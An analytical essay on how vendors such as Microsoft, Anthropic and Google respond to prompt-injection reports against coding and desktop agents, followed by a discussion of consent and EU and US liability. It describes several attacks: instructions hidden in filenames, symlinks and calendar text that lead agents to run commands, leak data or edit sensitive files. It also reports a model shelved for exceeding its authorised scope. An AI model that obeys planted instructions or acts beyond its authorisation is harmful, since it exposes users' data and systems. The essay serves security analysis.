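Microsoft declined a report about Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for programmers, because of an existing feature. In Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the attacker hides an instruction in a file's name. The harness sends the names of files in the open folder along with the user's request, so the user doesn't have to mention the file. In Tenable's test, the assistant ran a program from the folder, and the program sent data from the computer to a website. The attack didn't work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Tenable rated it Medium.

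Tenable first contacted GitHub in July 2025 and got a decision from Microsoft in October. Some of the delay came from confusion about where to send the report, and some came because Tenable did not see requests for a video until weeks later. Microsoft concluded that the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a Visual Studio Code feature that asks users whether they trust the people who wrote a folder's files and restricts what the editor does if they say no.

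That is reasonable for a programmer who was going to run the project anyway, since running a stranger's code is dangerous with or without an agent. It is less convincing for someone who opened the folder to read the code and clicked "trust" because the editor worked badly otherwise. They agreed to trust the files, but probably didn't imagine that an agent could treat a file's name as an instruction.

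### Before and after the trust prompt

Anthropic relies on a similar prompt in Claude Code. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a malicious project that ran an attacker's commands as soon as someone opened Claude Code in it. Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed", because a user who trusts a folder also trusts its configuration. It gave Phoenix Security a similar answer about programs that supply login details, and compared the behaviour to a feature of git, a tool for tracking changes to code.

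Anthropic treated it as a defect when code ran before the user had answered the trust prompt. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two such flaws, both patched. The attacker gains much the same power in all these cases, which differ in whether the user had answered the prompt when the code ran.

However, the click doesn't rule out every complaint about a project's configuration. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of Check Point Research, reported that malicious project settings could run commands and steal access keys when someone opened the project. Anthropic worked with them and fixed every reported flaw before they published.

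Wiz's *GhostApproval* offers the best comparison between vendors because Wiz reported the same basic flaw to six companies. The flaw involves symbolic links, which look like files but redirect to other files elsewhere on the computer. When the user asked the agent to set up a project containing such a link, the agent wrote through it to a sensitive file outside the project. Several products asked permission but showed only the link's harmless name. Others changed the file before the user could object.

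Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw Wiz reported. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had sent no further update by the time Wiz published in July 2026. Anthropic said that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", the phrase it had used about LayerX's report a few days earlier. Anthropic considered the decision the user's, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

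Wiz objects that people can't give meaningful consent if the approval prompt names the wrong file. In its test, Claude had identified the real target in its written reasoning, but the prompt did not show it. Wiz has the better argument, because Anthropic could show the true location in the prompt and users would lose nothing.

Claude Code did gain such a warning, even though Anthropic declined to call the issue a vulnerability. The two companies' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the first warning missed the case that Wiz tested.

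### What the patched cases have in common

The table compares the main cases. "Operator" means the person who set up an automated workflow.

| Case | Reported harm | Was a stated restriction broken? | Had the user opted in? | What a fix would remove | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Company data leaks to a stranger | Yes, several filters | No | Almost nothing | Patched |
| Claude Code Action (Novee) | Secret keys leak | Yes, checks on commands | The operator installed it with default settings | Some automatic commands and downloads | Patched repeatedly |
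| Gemini CLI | A stranger's commands run | Yes for the command list, no for folder trust | The operator chose to run it unattended | Automatic trust, which existing workflows used | Patched, with a revised trust model |
| ServiceNow agents | Private tickets leak and records change | Arguably, since the attacker could not open the ticket | No, on by default | Some unsupervised cooperation | Documented, left on |
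| MCP local servers | Commands run on servers and personal computers | Not in MCP itself | The developer adopted the standard method | Freedom to start any program | Declined |
| Copilot Chat | Data leaks from the user's computer | No | The user trusted the folder | Some context for the model, or some automatic steps | Declined |
| Symbolic links in Claude Code | A sensitive file changes | Arguably, since the prompt named the wrong file | The user trusted the folder and approved the edit | Nothing | Declined, but the product now warns |

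Vendors are most likely to patch when a restriction is broken. They can then fix the product by making it do what it already claims to do, which gives customers little to complain about. Vendors also tend to patch when the victim made no risky choice, and when the fix leaves the product's main use intact.

Google and ServiceNow are exceptions. Google changed folder trust even though it worked as built and the fix disrupted its customers. ServiceNow left its default unchanged even though its access rules kept the attacker out of the private ticket, its customers had not opted in, and narrower settings existed. It could say that no access rule had failed, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. Whether a restriction was broken depends on whether one looks at the attacker or at the agent.

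A handful of such cases can't establish a rule about vendors in general. Suppose three of six cases end in a patch, and some feature is also present in three of the six. By chance alone, the feature would match the patches exactly one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases from six. Someone who tried five unrelated features of this kind would find at least one perfect match with probability

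1 − (19/20)⁵ ≈ 23%

The features in the table are also related. A broken restriction is often easy to fix, so it is hard to tell whether vendors patch it because they promised it would work or because the fix is easy.

The public record is also a poor sample. Researchers have more reason to write about a critical flaw or a stubborn vendor than about a dull report that ended in a small fix. If a vendor refuses quietly and the researcher gives up, the public never learns of it. The researchers' accounts are often partly advertising, since AppOmni, OX and Wiz all mention their own products for detecting the problem they describe. Researchers have studied Claude Code intensively, so many of the known refusals and patches involve it.

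GhostApproval avoids some of these problems because the products all had the same basic flaw. They differed in how they asked for approval, so it was not a controlled experiment. But Google and Anthropic both showed users a prompt with the misleading name, and only Google accepted that this was a vulnerability, so their decisions evidently depended on more than the technical facts.

### Changes short of a patch

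A vendor can reduce the risk from a behaviour without treating it as a vulnerability. This avoids setting a precedent for similar reports and lets customers keep the feature in some form.

Writing new documentation takes the vendor the least effort. ServiceNow's email to customers was better than an unannounced edit to a help page because it reached people who had already set up their agents, but those customers still had to make the changes themselves.

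Narrowing an agent's permissions keeps the feature but reduces what an attacker can do with it. With AppOmni's separate teams, a ticket-categorising agent taken over by an injected instruction can recruit only the agents needed for that job. But the restriction has to hold when the agent acts, and Gemini CLI's command list did not. An operator who thought the agent could run only one harmless command was probably worse off than one who knew there was no limit.

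An opt-in setting keeps a feature off until someone turns it on. This protects everyone who would never have used the feature, which may be most customers. It does much less for those who need the feature, because turning it on leaves them as exposed as before. Gemini CLI's new trust setting has this weakness. When a workflow stops loading its settings, its operator may find the line in the advisory that restores trust and copy it without reading the advice above it.

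A vendor can also change a default without switching the feature off. For example, ServiceNow could let agents cooperate freely when they read and summarise, but require approval by default for tools that send email. Companies that wanted full automation could remove the requirement, but someone there would have to decide to do so.

Another option is a sandbox, and OX Security advises customers to run MCP services in one, but a sandbox can fall short. Codex already had one, with a list of protected locations, yet Meged's attack passed through a file that both stages of the workflow shared. OpenAI's isolated jobs prevent this sharing, which will inconvenience anyone who relied on one stage leaving files for the next.

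### How Microsoft came to block Office macros

Microsoft Office macros are an older example of a useful feature that stayed open to abuse for years. A macro is a small program saved inside a document. Companies use macros to fill in forms, update reports and move data between spreadsheets, but criminals also use them to install malware, usually by emailing a document and persuading the recipient to let its macro run.

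For years, Office disabled macros when a document opened but showed a bar with a button to enable them. Attackers put instructions to press the button in their documents. They might claim in a fake invoice that its contents would appear only after the reader enabled macros. The user's agreement to run the macro was only nominal, like a Claude Code user's agreement to an edit when the prompt doesn't show its real target.

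Microsoft tightened the setting in stages:

- **March 2016:** Microsoft gave administrators a policy for Office 2016 that blocked macros in files from the internet. Companies had to turn it on.
- **7 February 2022:** It announced that five Office programs on Windows, including Word and Excel, would block these macros by default. It said attackers were sending macros to people who enabled them without realising the danger, and that the results included malware, stolen identities and lost data.
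- **April 2022:** The change began to reach users of preview versions.
- **July 2022:** Microsoft rolled the change back after complaints, saying it wanted to make it easier to use. It resumed the rollout later the same month with clearer instructions.

Microsoft kept macros in Office and did not declare them a vulnerability. Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Office now blocks macros in files with this label. Macros in files on a company's own server can still run. A user who needs a macro from outside can remove the label in the file's properties, but this takes several deliberate steps, whereas previously an attacker only had to persuade the user to click one button.

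The new default made one easy and familiar attack harder, but it didn't end malware by email. The email-security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, while other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, became more common. Most of that period came before the new default had reached ordinary users, so attackers seem to have switched partly in anticipation.

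Office can apply the rule easily because a document is a single file with one origin, while an agent's context mixes text from many sources. If agents needed new approval for commands after outside text entered their context, a long session might require it for nearly every command. This default would suit an assistant that seldom runs commands, as in LayerX's calendar test, better than a programming agent that runs hundreds.

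### A defect before release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Under that standard, an agent fails if it does anything that no one authorised, even without an attacker or a broken security boundary. Many vulnerability programmes would struggle to handle the same complaint about a released product, particularly if the agent had harmed only its own user. OpenAI has not published the test results, so it is unclear how often the model exceeded its authorisation or how serious the cases were.

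Before release, a vendor also cannot say that users accepted the risk, because no customer has clicked "trust" or "Allow always". Delaying the release loses the vendor revenue and time, but a stricter design won't break any customer's workflow. By the time LayerX published its report, people were already using desktop extensions, and Anthropic could point to permissions they had granted.

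## What users, deployers and vendors each answer for

When Anthropic declined to patch the calendar attack, it put the responsibility on whoever had set up the tools. Its spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, gave CSO Online an argument with roughly four steps:

1. Users choose which local MCP servers to run.
2. They also grant those servers their permissions.
3. A server can reach only what the user's permissions allow.
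4. So the boundary is "defined by the user's configuration choices and their system's existing security controls".

On this view, Anthropic answers for an app that does more than its settings allow, and users answer for everything the settings do allow.

The first three steps are largely true, but they don't establish the fourth. Martinez said users have "full control" over the servers and their permissions. But Claude Desktop's permissions applied to each tool separately, so a user who wanted to keep calendar text out of commands had to approve each command by hand or give up one of the tools.

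The computer's own controls add little protection here, because an operating system generally treats a program that Claude starts as if the user had started it. Steven Eric Fisher, an independent adviser and former director of cybersecurity, risk and compliance at Walmart, told CSO Online that AI desktop extensions don't manage identity and privileges the way a mature operating system does. IT departments can set some limits around the desktop, which Fisher compared to the ropes around a wrestling ring because they don't control what happens inside.

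### How far the commentators agree with Anthropic

Roy Ben Alta holds that chaining actions is the purpose of an agent, and concludes that the fix is "proper deployment controls", as with any business software that has privileged access. He thinks companies should decide which extensions their staff may run and monitor how they use them. He also thinks Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries and its handling of prompts. His remedy assumes that a company deploys the agent, but someone who installs Claude Desktop at home has no IT department to set these controls.

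Rock Lambros calls the attack the predictable result of connecting a harmless data source to a privileged command tool "without a confirmation gate". This probably overstates the case, because the app seems to have asked for approval by default. His point that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code is stronger. But people install a tool like Desktop Commander so Claude can work on their real files and programs, and a sandbox strict enough to contain the attack might have prevented much of that work.

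Frank Dickson says Anthropic "does not get a pass", but he also says organisations should expect such mistakes from startups and protect themselves. This is sound advice for customers but a poor reason to make them bear the losses, because a vendor is no less responsible for a mistake that people expected. Dickson also treats the case as a lesson about controlling browsers, although desktop extensions run outside the browser.

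Fisher also blames the slow pace of industry standards. Without a common standard, he says, a vendor could at best produce its own "whack-a-mole" system of rights. That would be a good excuse for the maker of a small extension, but it is a weaker one for Anthropic, which started MCP and controls the app that enforces the permissions. Anthropic could have made "Allow always" expire without anyone else's agreement.

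LayerX's Roy Paz acknowledges a "catch-22" in which people have to give AI tools deep access to sensitive data to get the productivity benefits (Underhill, 2026, *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*).

### When consent moves responsibility

A customer's consent can relieve a company of responsibility, but a click is weak evidence of consent. For an agent, four questions seem to matter:

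- **Knowledge:** Did the user know that a stranger's text could steer the agent?
- **Foresight:** Could they tell that these particular tools might combine in this way?
- **Control:** Could they limit the combination themselves?
- **Alternative:** Was there a safer setting that would still have done the job?

The last question is needed because a user who rejects a useless setting has shown only that they want the product to work. The answers can also be partial, so a user who meets some of the conditions may reasonably bear some of the responsibility.

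Consent covers only the person who gives it. If a hijacked agent on a programmer's laptop sends a client's records to a criminal, the programmer's consent doesn't determine what anyone owes the client.

Granting permissions one tool at a time makes risks particularly hard for users to foresee. A user who grants seven permissions opens twelve paths between tools without being asked about any of those paths. Suppose the user connects a calendar in March, when doing so poses no danger, and a tool that runs commands in June. In June they are agreeing to exactly the tool they want, and they have no particular reason to think about the calendar.

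Tools connected to an agent, like medicines, can each be safe alone but dangerous together. A patient who accepts two medicines hasn't thereby accepted their interaction, and people expect the pharmacist to check for one because the pharmacist can see both prescriptions. The company that makes the agent's harness is in the best position to check for dangerous combinations of tools, because the harness holds the list of connected tools. The maker of a calendar connector generally can't know what else the user has installed.

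Computers have always let people combine programs. Someone who copies a command from a website into a terminal can wreck their machine, and few people would blame the maker of the browser. That person sees the command and runs it themselves each time, whereas an agent may combine two tools months after the user last thought about either.

### A developer, an office worker and a company

A programmer who has Claude run hundreds of commands a day and has clicked "Allow always" probably knows about prompt injection and could work out that calendar text might reach the command tool. They can also disconnect the calendar. It is less clear that they have a workable alternative, because approving hundreds of commands by hand would defeat the purpose of automating them, and desktop extensions had no sandbox. But a programmer could use Claude Code, which had one. Anthropic's argument works fairly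 well for this person, who accepted a risk they understood in return for something they wanted. It works less well if the laptop also holds the keys to software that thousands of other people use.

An office worker who has heard that extensions are for everyone might connect their calendar with one click and install a command tool with another, perhaps to tidy up some folders. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory Claude Desktop Extensions Tool Chaining Vulnerability* warns that one-click installation lets people accumulate extensions without a security review, and that a marketplace may lead them to assume someone has vetted its contents. Their experience with browsers is also misleading. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*, these extensions look very similar to Chrome's at first, but Chrome runs its extensions in a sandbox.

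The office worker also has no practical way to check the tools. The same article reports that the firm Koi Security found serious flaws, with a severity score of 8.9, in three of Anthropic's official extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The flaws were ordinary mistakes in handling input, and if Anthropic's developers missed them, an office worker can't be expected to find them.

This user lacks both knowledge and foresight. They did have a good alternative, since they run few commands and could have left the approval prompts on with only an occasional extra click. That gives Anthropic a partial defence. However, Anthropic advised users to reserve "Allow always" for tools they trusted, and this user did trust the tool. The danger came from the calendar text it read. Most of the responsibility should therefore stay with the company that designed the choice and marketed the product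 to people like them.

A company that deploys an agent to its staff can meet more of the conditions. It can employ people who understand prompt injection, test the tools together before anyone uses them, and block the ones it doesn't need. If it sets a command tool to "Always allow" for everyone, the staff are never asked to approve that tool's use, so Martinez's argument about the user applies to the company instead. Lambros thinks every company deploying agents should ask whether it restricted tool chaining beforehand or "hand[ed] the intern the master key".

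A company can use only the controls that exist, and those apply to each tool separately. Fisher similarly says that IT staff can't directly fix what the tools lack. Geordie adds that employees may install extensions without the organisation's knowledge. Unless leaving a restriction switched off counts as agreement, a company in that position has agreed to very little.

### What each party can do

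The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls agent security a shared responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that guidance to each party should cover the layers that party directly controls. For the calendar attack, that principle gives roughly the following division:

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
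|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted instructions | Guarantee that the model always will |
| Harness provider | Ask for approval, let permissions expire, isolate tools, limit what passes between them | Know what the user meant by a vague request |
| Tool provider | Limit what its own tool can do and describe it accurately | See which other tools the user has connected |
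| Deployer | Block tools, require approval, restrict access, keep logs | Add controls inside a harness it doesn't make |
| User | Choose tools, keep prompts on, make narrow requests | Inspect the tools' code or follow data between them |

When Claude Desktop runs Anthropic's own models, Anthropic fills the roles in the first two rows of the table. It also runs the extension directory, so "shared responsibility" may suggest a more even split than there is.

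The Forum gives developers and deployers much clearer jobs than tool and harness providers. Developers can anticipate how customers are likely to deploy their models, and they have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection. Deployers can put the agent in a sandbox, give it the least access it needs and watch for unusual behaviour. But the entry for tool and harness providers only defines who they are. Later in the brief, the Forum calls the harness a "natural control point" for monitoring and enforcement. It would have been more useful to say what harness providers should do with that control, since no other party can govern what passes between tools.

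The Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions users have granted. It stresses the importance of equipping users to understand the risks and to grant and revoke permissions, though that work falls mostly to others. It also asks whether approval steps that people click through create an "illusion of oversight".

One remedy the Forum considers promising is to grant each permission only for the task that needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards. The Forum acknowledges that this would make agents less usable, because many people want them for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from their inbox. These users would presumably have to grant access again each day.

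Government guidance is similar, though home users can't follow all of it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting access, which they can do by leaving a tool disconnected, and sandboxing, which they can't easily add to another company's app. The Forum, citing guidance on MCP that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, says that the security of MCP's access controls depends on how well developers implement them, not on the protocol alone.

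### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Forum's advice is voluntary, but some vendors' duties are becoming law. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to a device or network, which appears to include Claude Desktop. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The EU postponed parts of its separate AI Act in July 2026 (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*), but in September the European Commission was still giving the 2027 date for the Cyber Resilience Act (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

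cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* reproduces the annex that contains the Act's technical requirements. A manufacturer must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with "a secure by default configuration" where its risk assessment makes these requirements applicable. A business customer can agree to less secure defaults, but only for a product tailor-made for it. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

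A vendor couldn't escape these duties just by calling a behaviour intended. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour outside the vendor's threat model. But the annex refers to *exploitable* vulnerabilities, which an attacker could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". Anthropic could argue that a flaw doesn't meet this description if attackers can use it only after the user has turned off the approval prompts, and that an app that asks for approval is secure by default.

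Those are decent arguments, but a manufacturer has to assess "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as the intended purpose. A vendor can foresee that people will click "Allow always" if an app keeps offering it. The intended purpose also depends partly on promotional material, and Anthropic promoted extensions to people who weren't developers. A vendor in that position would struggle to justify a risk assessment that considered only careful programmers.

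Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is maliciously exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe security incident has affected the product. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a flaw with no evidence of malicious exploitation doesn't trigger this duty by itself. LayerX's demonstration therefore wouldn't have required a report even if it had come after that date.

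A real calendar attack might require an incident report even if the vendor denied that its product had a vulnerability, because severe incidents include those that lead to malicious code running on the user's systems. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2.5% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €600 million.

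### Compensation for defective software in the EU

Authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, while people who suffer harm can claim compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software as a product. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

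The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so it wouldn't have applied to LayerX's test. The EU corrected the date in May, but some law firms still give 9 December. Each member state must also write the rules into national law. In late October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had made significant progress and Spain was at an early stage.

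A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider how the vendor presented the product, whom it was for, how people would foreseeably use it, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, "including by means of inter-connection". This last factor comes close to describing tool chaining. A vendor whose app exists to connect tools would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect users to connect a calendar and a command tool.

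Design is one of the things a court examines, so calling a behaviour "by design" is not a defence in itself. A vendor can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This exemption doesn't cover well-known dangers such as prompt injection, even if nobody can remove them.

A vendor would do better to argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to resist every injection, because no agent does. The claimant could reply that the agent lacked a more ordinary protection, such as a sandbox or a permission that expires. Lambros's comparison with Claude Code would then be useful evidence, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because a product isn't defective for the "sole reason" that a better one is available.

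The user's consent could help the vendor in two ways, though it isn't a complete defence. Clear warnings may reduce the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. It would have to decide whether clicking "Allow always" was careless, and might well consider what the user knew and what else they could have done. A third party's contribution to the damage, including an attacker's, doesn't reduce the vendor's liability.

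The directive covers only some kinds of harm. Suppose a real calendar attack had one of these results:

| Result of the attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The program erases someone's family photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| It makes a laptop unusable that the owner uses for both work and leisure | Probably, if this counts as damage to property |
| It erases a freelancer's work files | No, because the data was for professional use |
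| It copies private letters and leaves the originals intact | Probably not, because it destroyed and corrupted nothing |
| It transfers money out of a bank account | Probably not, because lost money alone isn't on the list |

Other laws, such as those on personal data, may still help in cases the directive leaves out. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose agent wipes its servers has to rely on its contract or on other national law.

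If a claimant's case is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the vendor fails to do so. In a dispute like LayerX's, logs might show whether the app had asked for approval. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply, a court would probably also presume a defect if the claimant proved that the vendor had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered.

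### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, and claimants still have to prove their case.

The rule also applies to deployers and users. If a company's agent sends one client's files to another, the company can't defend itself against the first client's lawsuit by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. If the calendar case arose in California, Anthropic could therefore argue that the attacker was partly at fault, which wouldn't reduce its liability under the European directive.

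AB 316 doesn't prevent a vendor from arguing that a behaviour was by design or that the user consented. But the first argument could backfire, because a vendor that has told researchers a behaviour is expected can hardly claim afterwards that it was unforeseeable. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers can't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability.

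How judges will treat either argument is uncertain. The new directive doesn't apply to older products, so no court can yet have decided a claim under it about a product that worked as designed. The main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act take effect in a year, and AB 316 has been in force for less than a year.

### What terms of service can change

Software vendors commonly offer their products "as is" and limit the damages they will pay. Such terms have much the same effect as Martinez's argument, because the customer accepts the risk in advance. They can be harsher, since a contract may bind someone who didn't know that two tools could be dangerous together. The practice extends to companies that deal with other people's agents. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

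The European directive overrides these terms for the harm it covers. A vendor can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, so someone who lost their family photographs could claim even after agreeing to take responsibility for everything the agent did. For harm outside the directive, the terms may still hold, subject to other national laws. AB 316 contains no rule about contracts.

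This makes businesses more dependent on their contracts. A bank can negotiate over logs, isolation and who pays for a failure. A firm with ten employees usually has to accept the standard terms, as a consumer does, but can't use the directive to avoid them. People outside the contract, such as a customer whose private support ticket an agent leaks, are in a different position because they never agreed to the agent vendor's terms.

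### Proposals to extend liability

The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, but incidents involving agents have since revived the debate about who should pay. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member drew a comparison with a phone charger exploding in someone's house and suggested that being innovative does not excuse a harmful product.

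According to Mondaq, Italy has acted on its own with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption that the AI caused the damage, and sue the defendant's liability insurer directly.

In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October that strict product liability should cover software and AI. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate.
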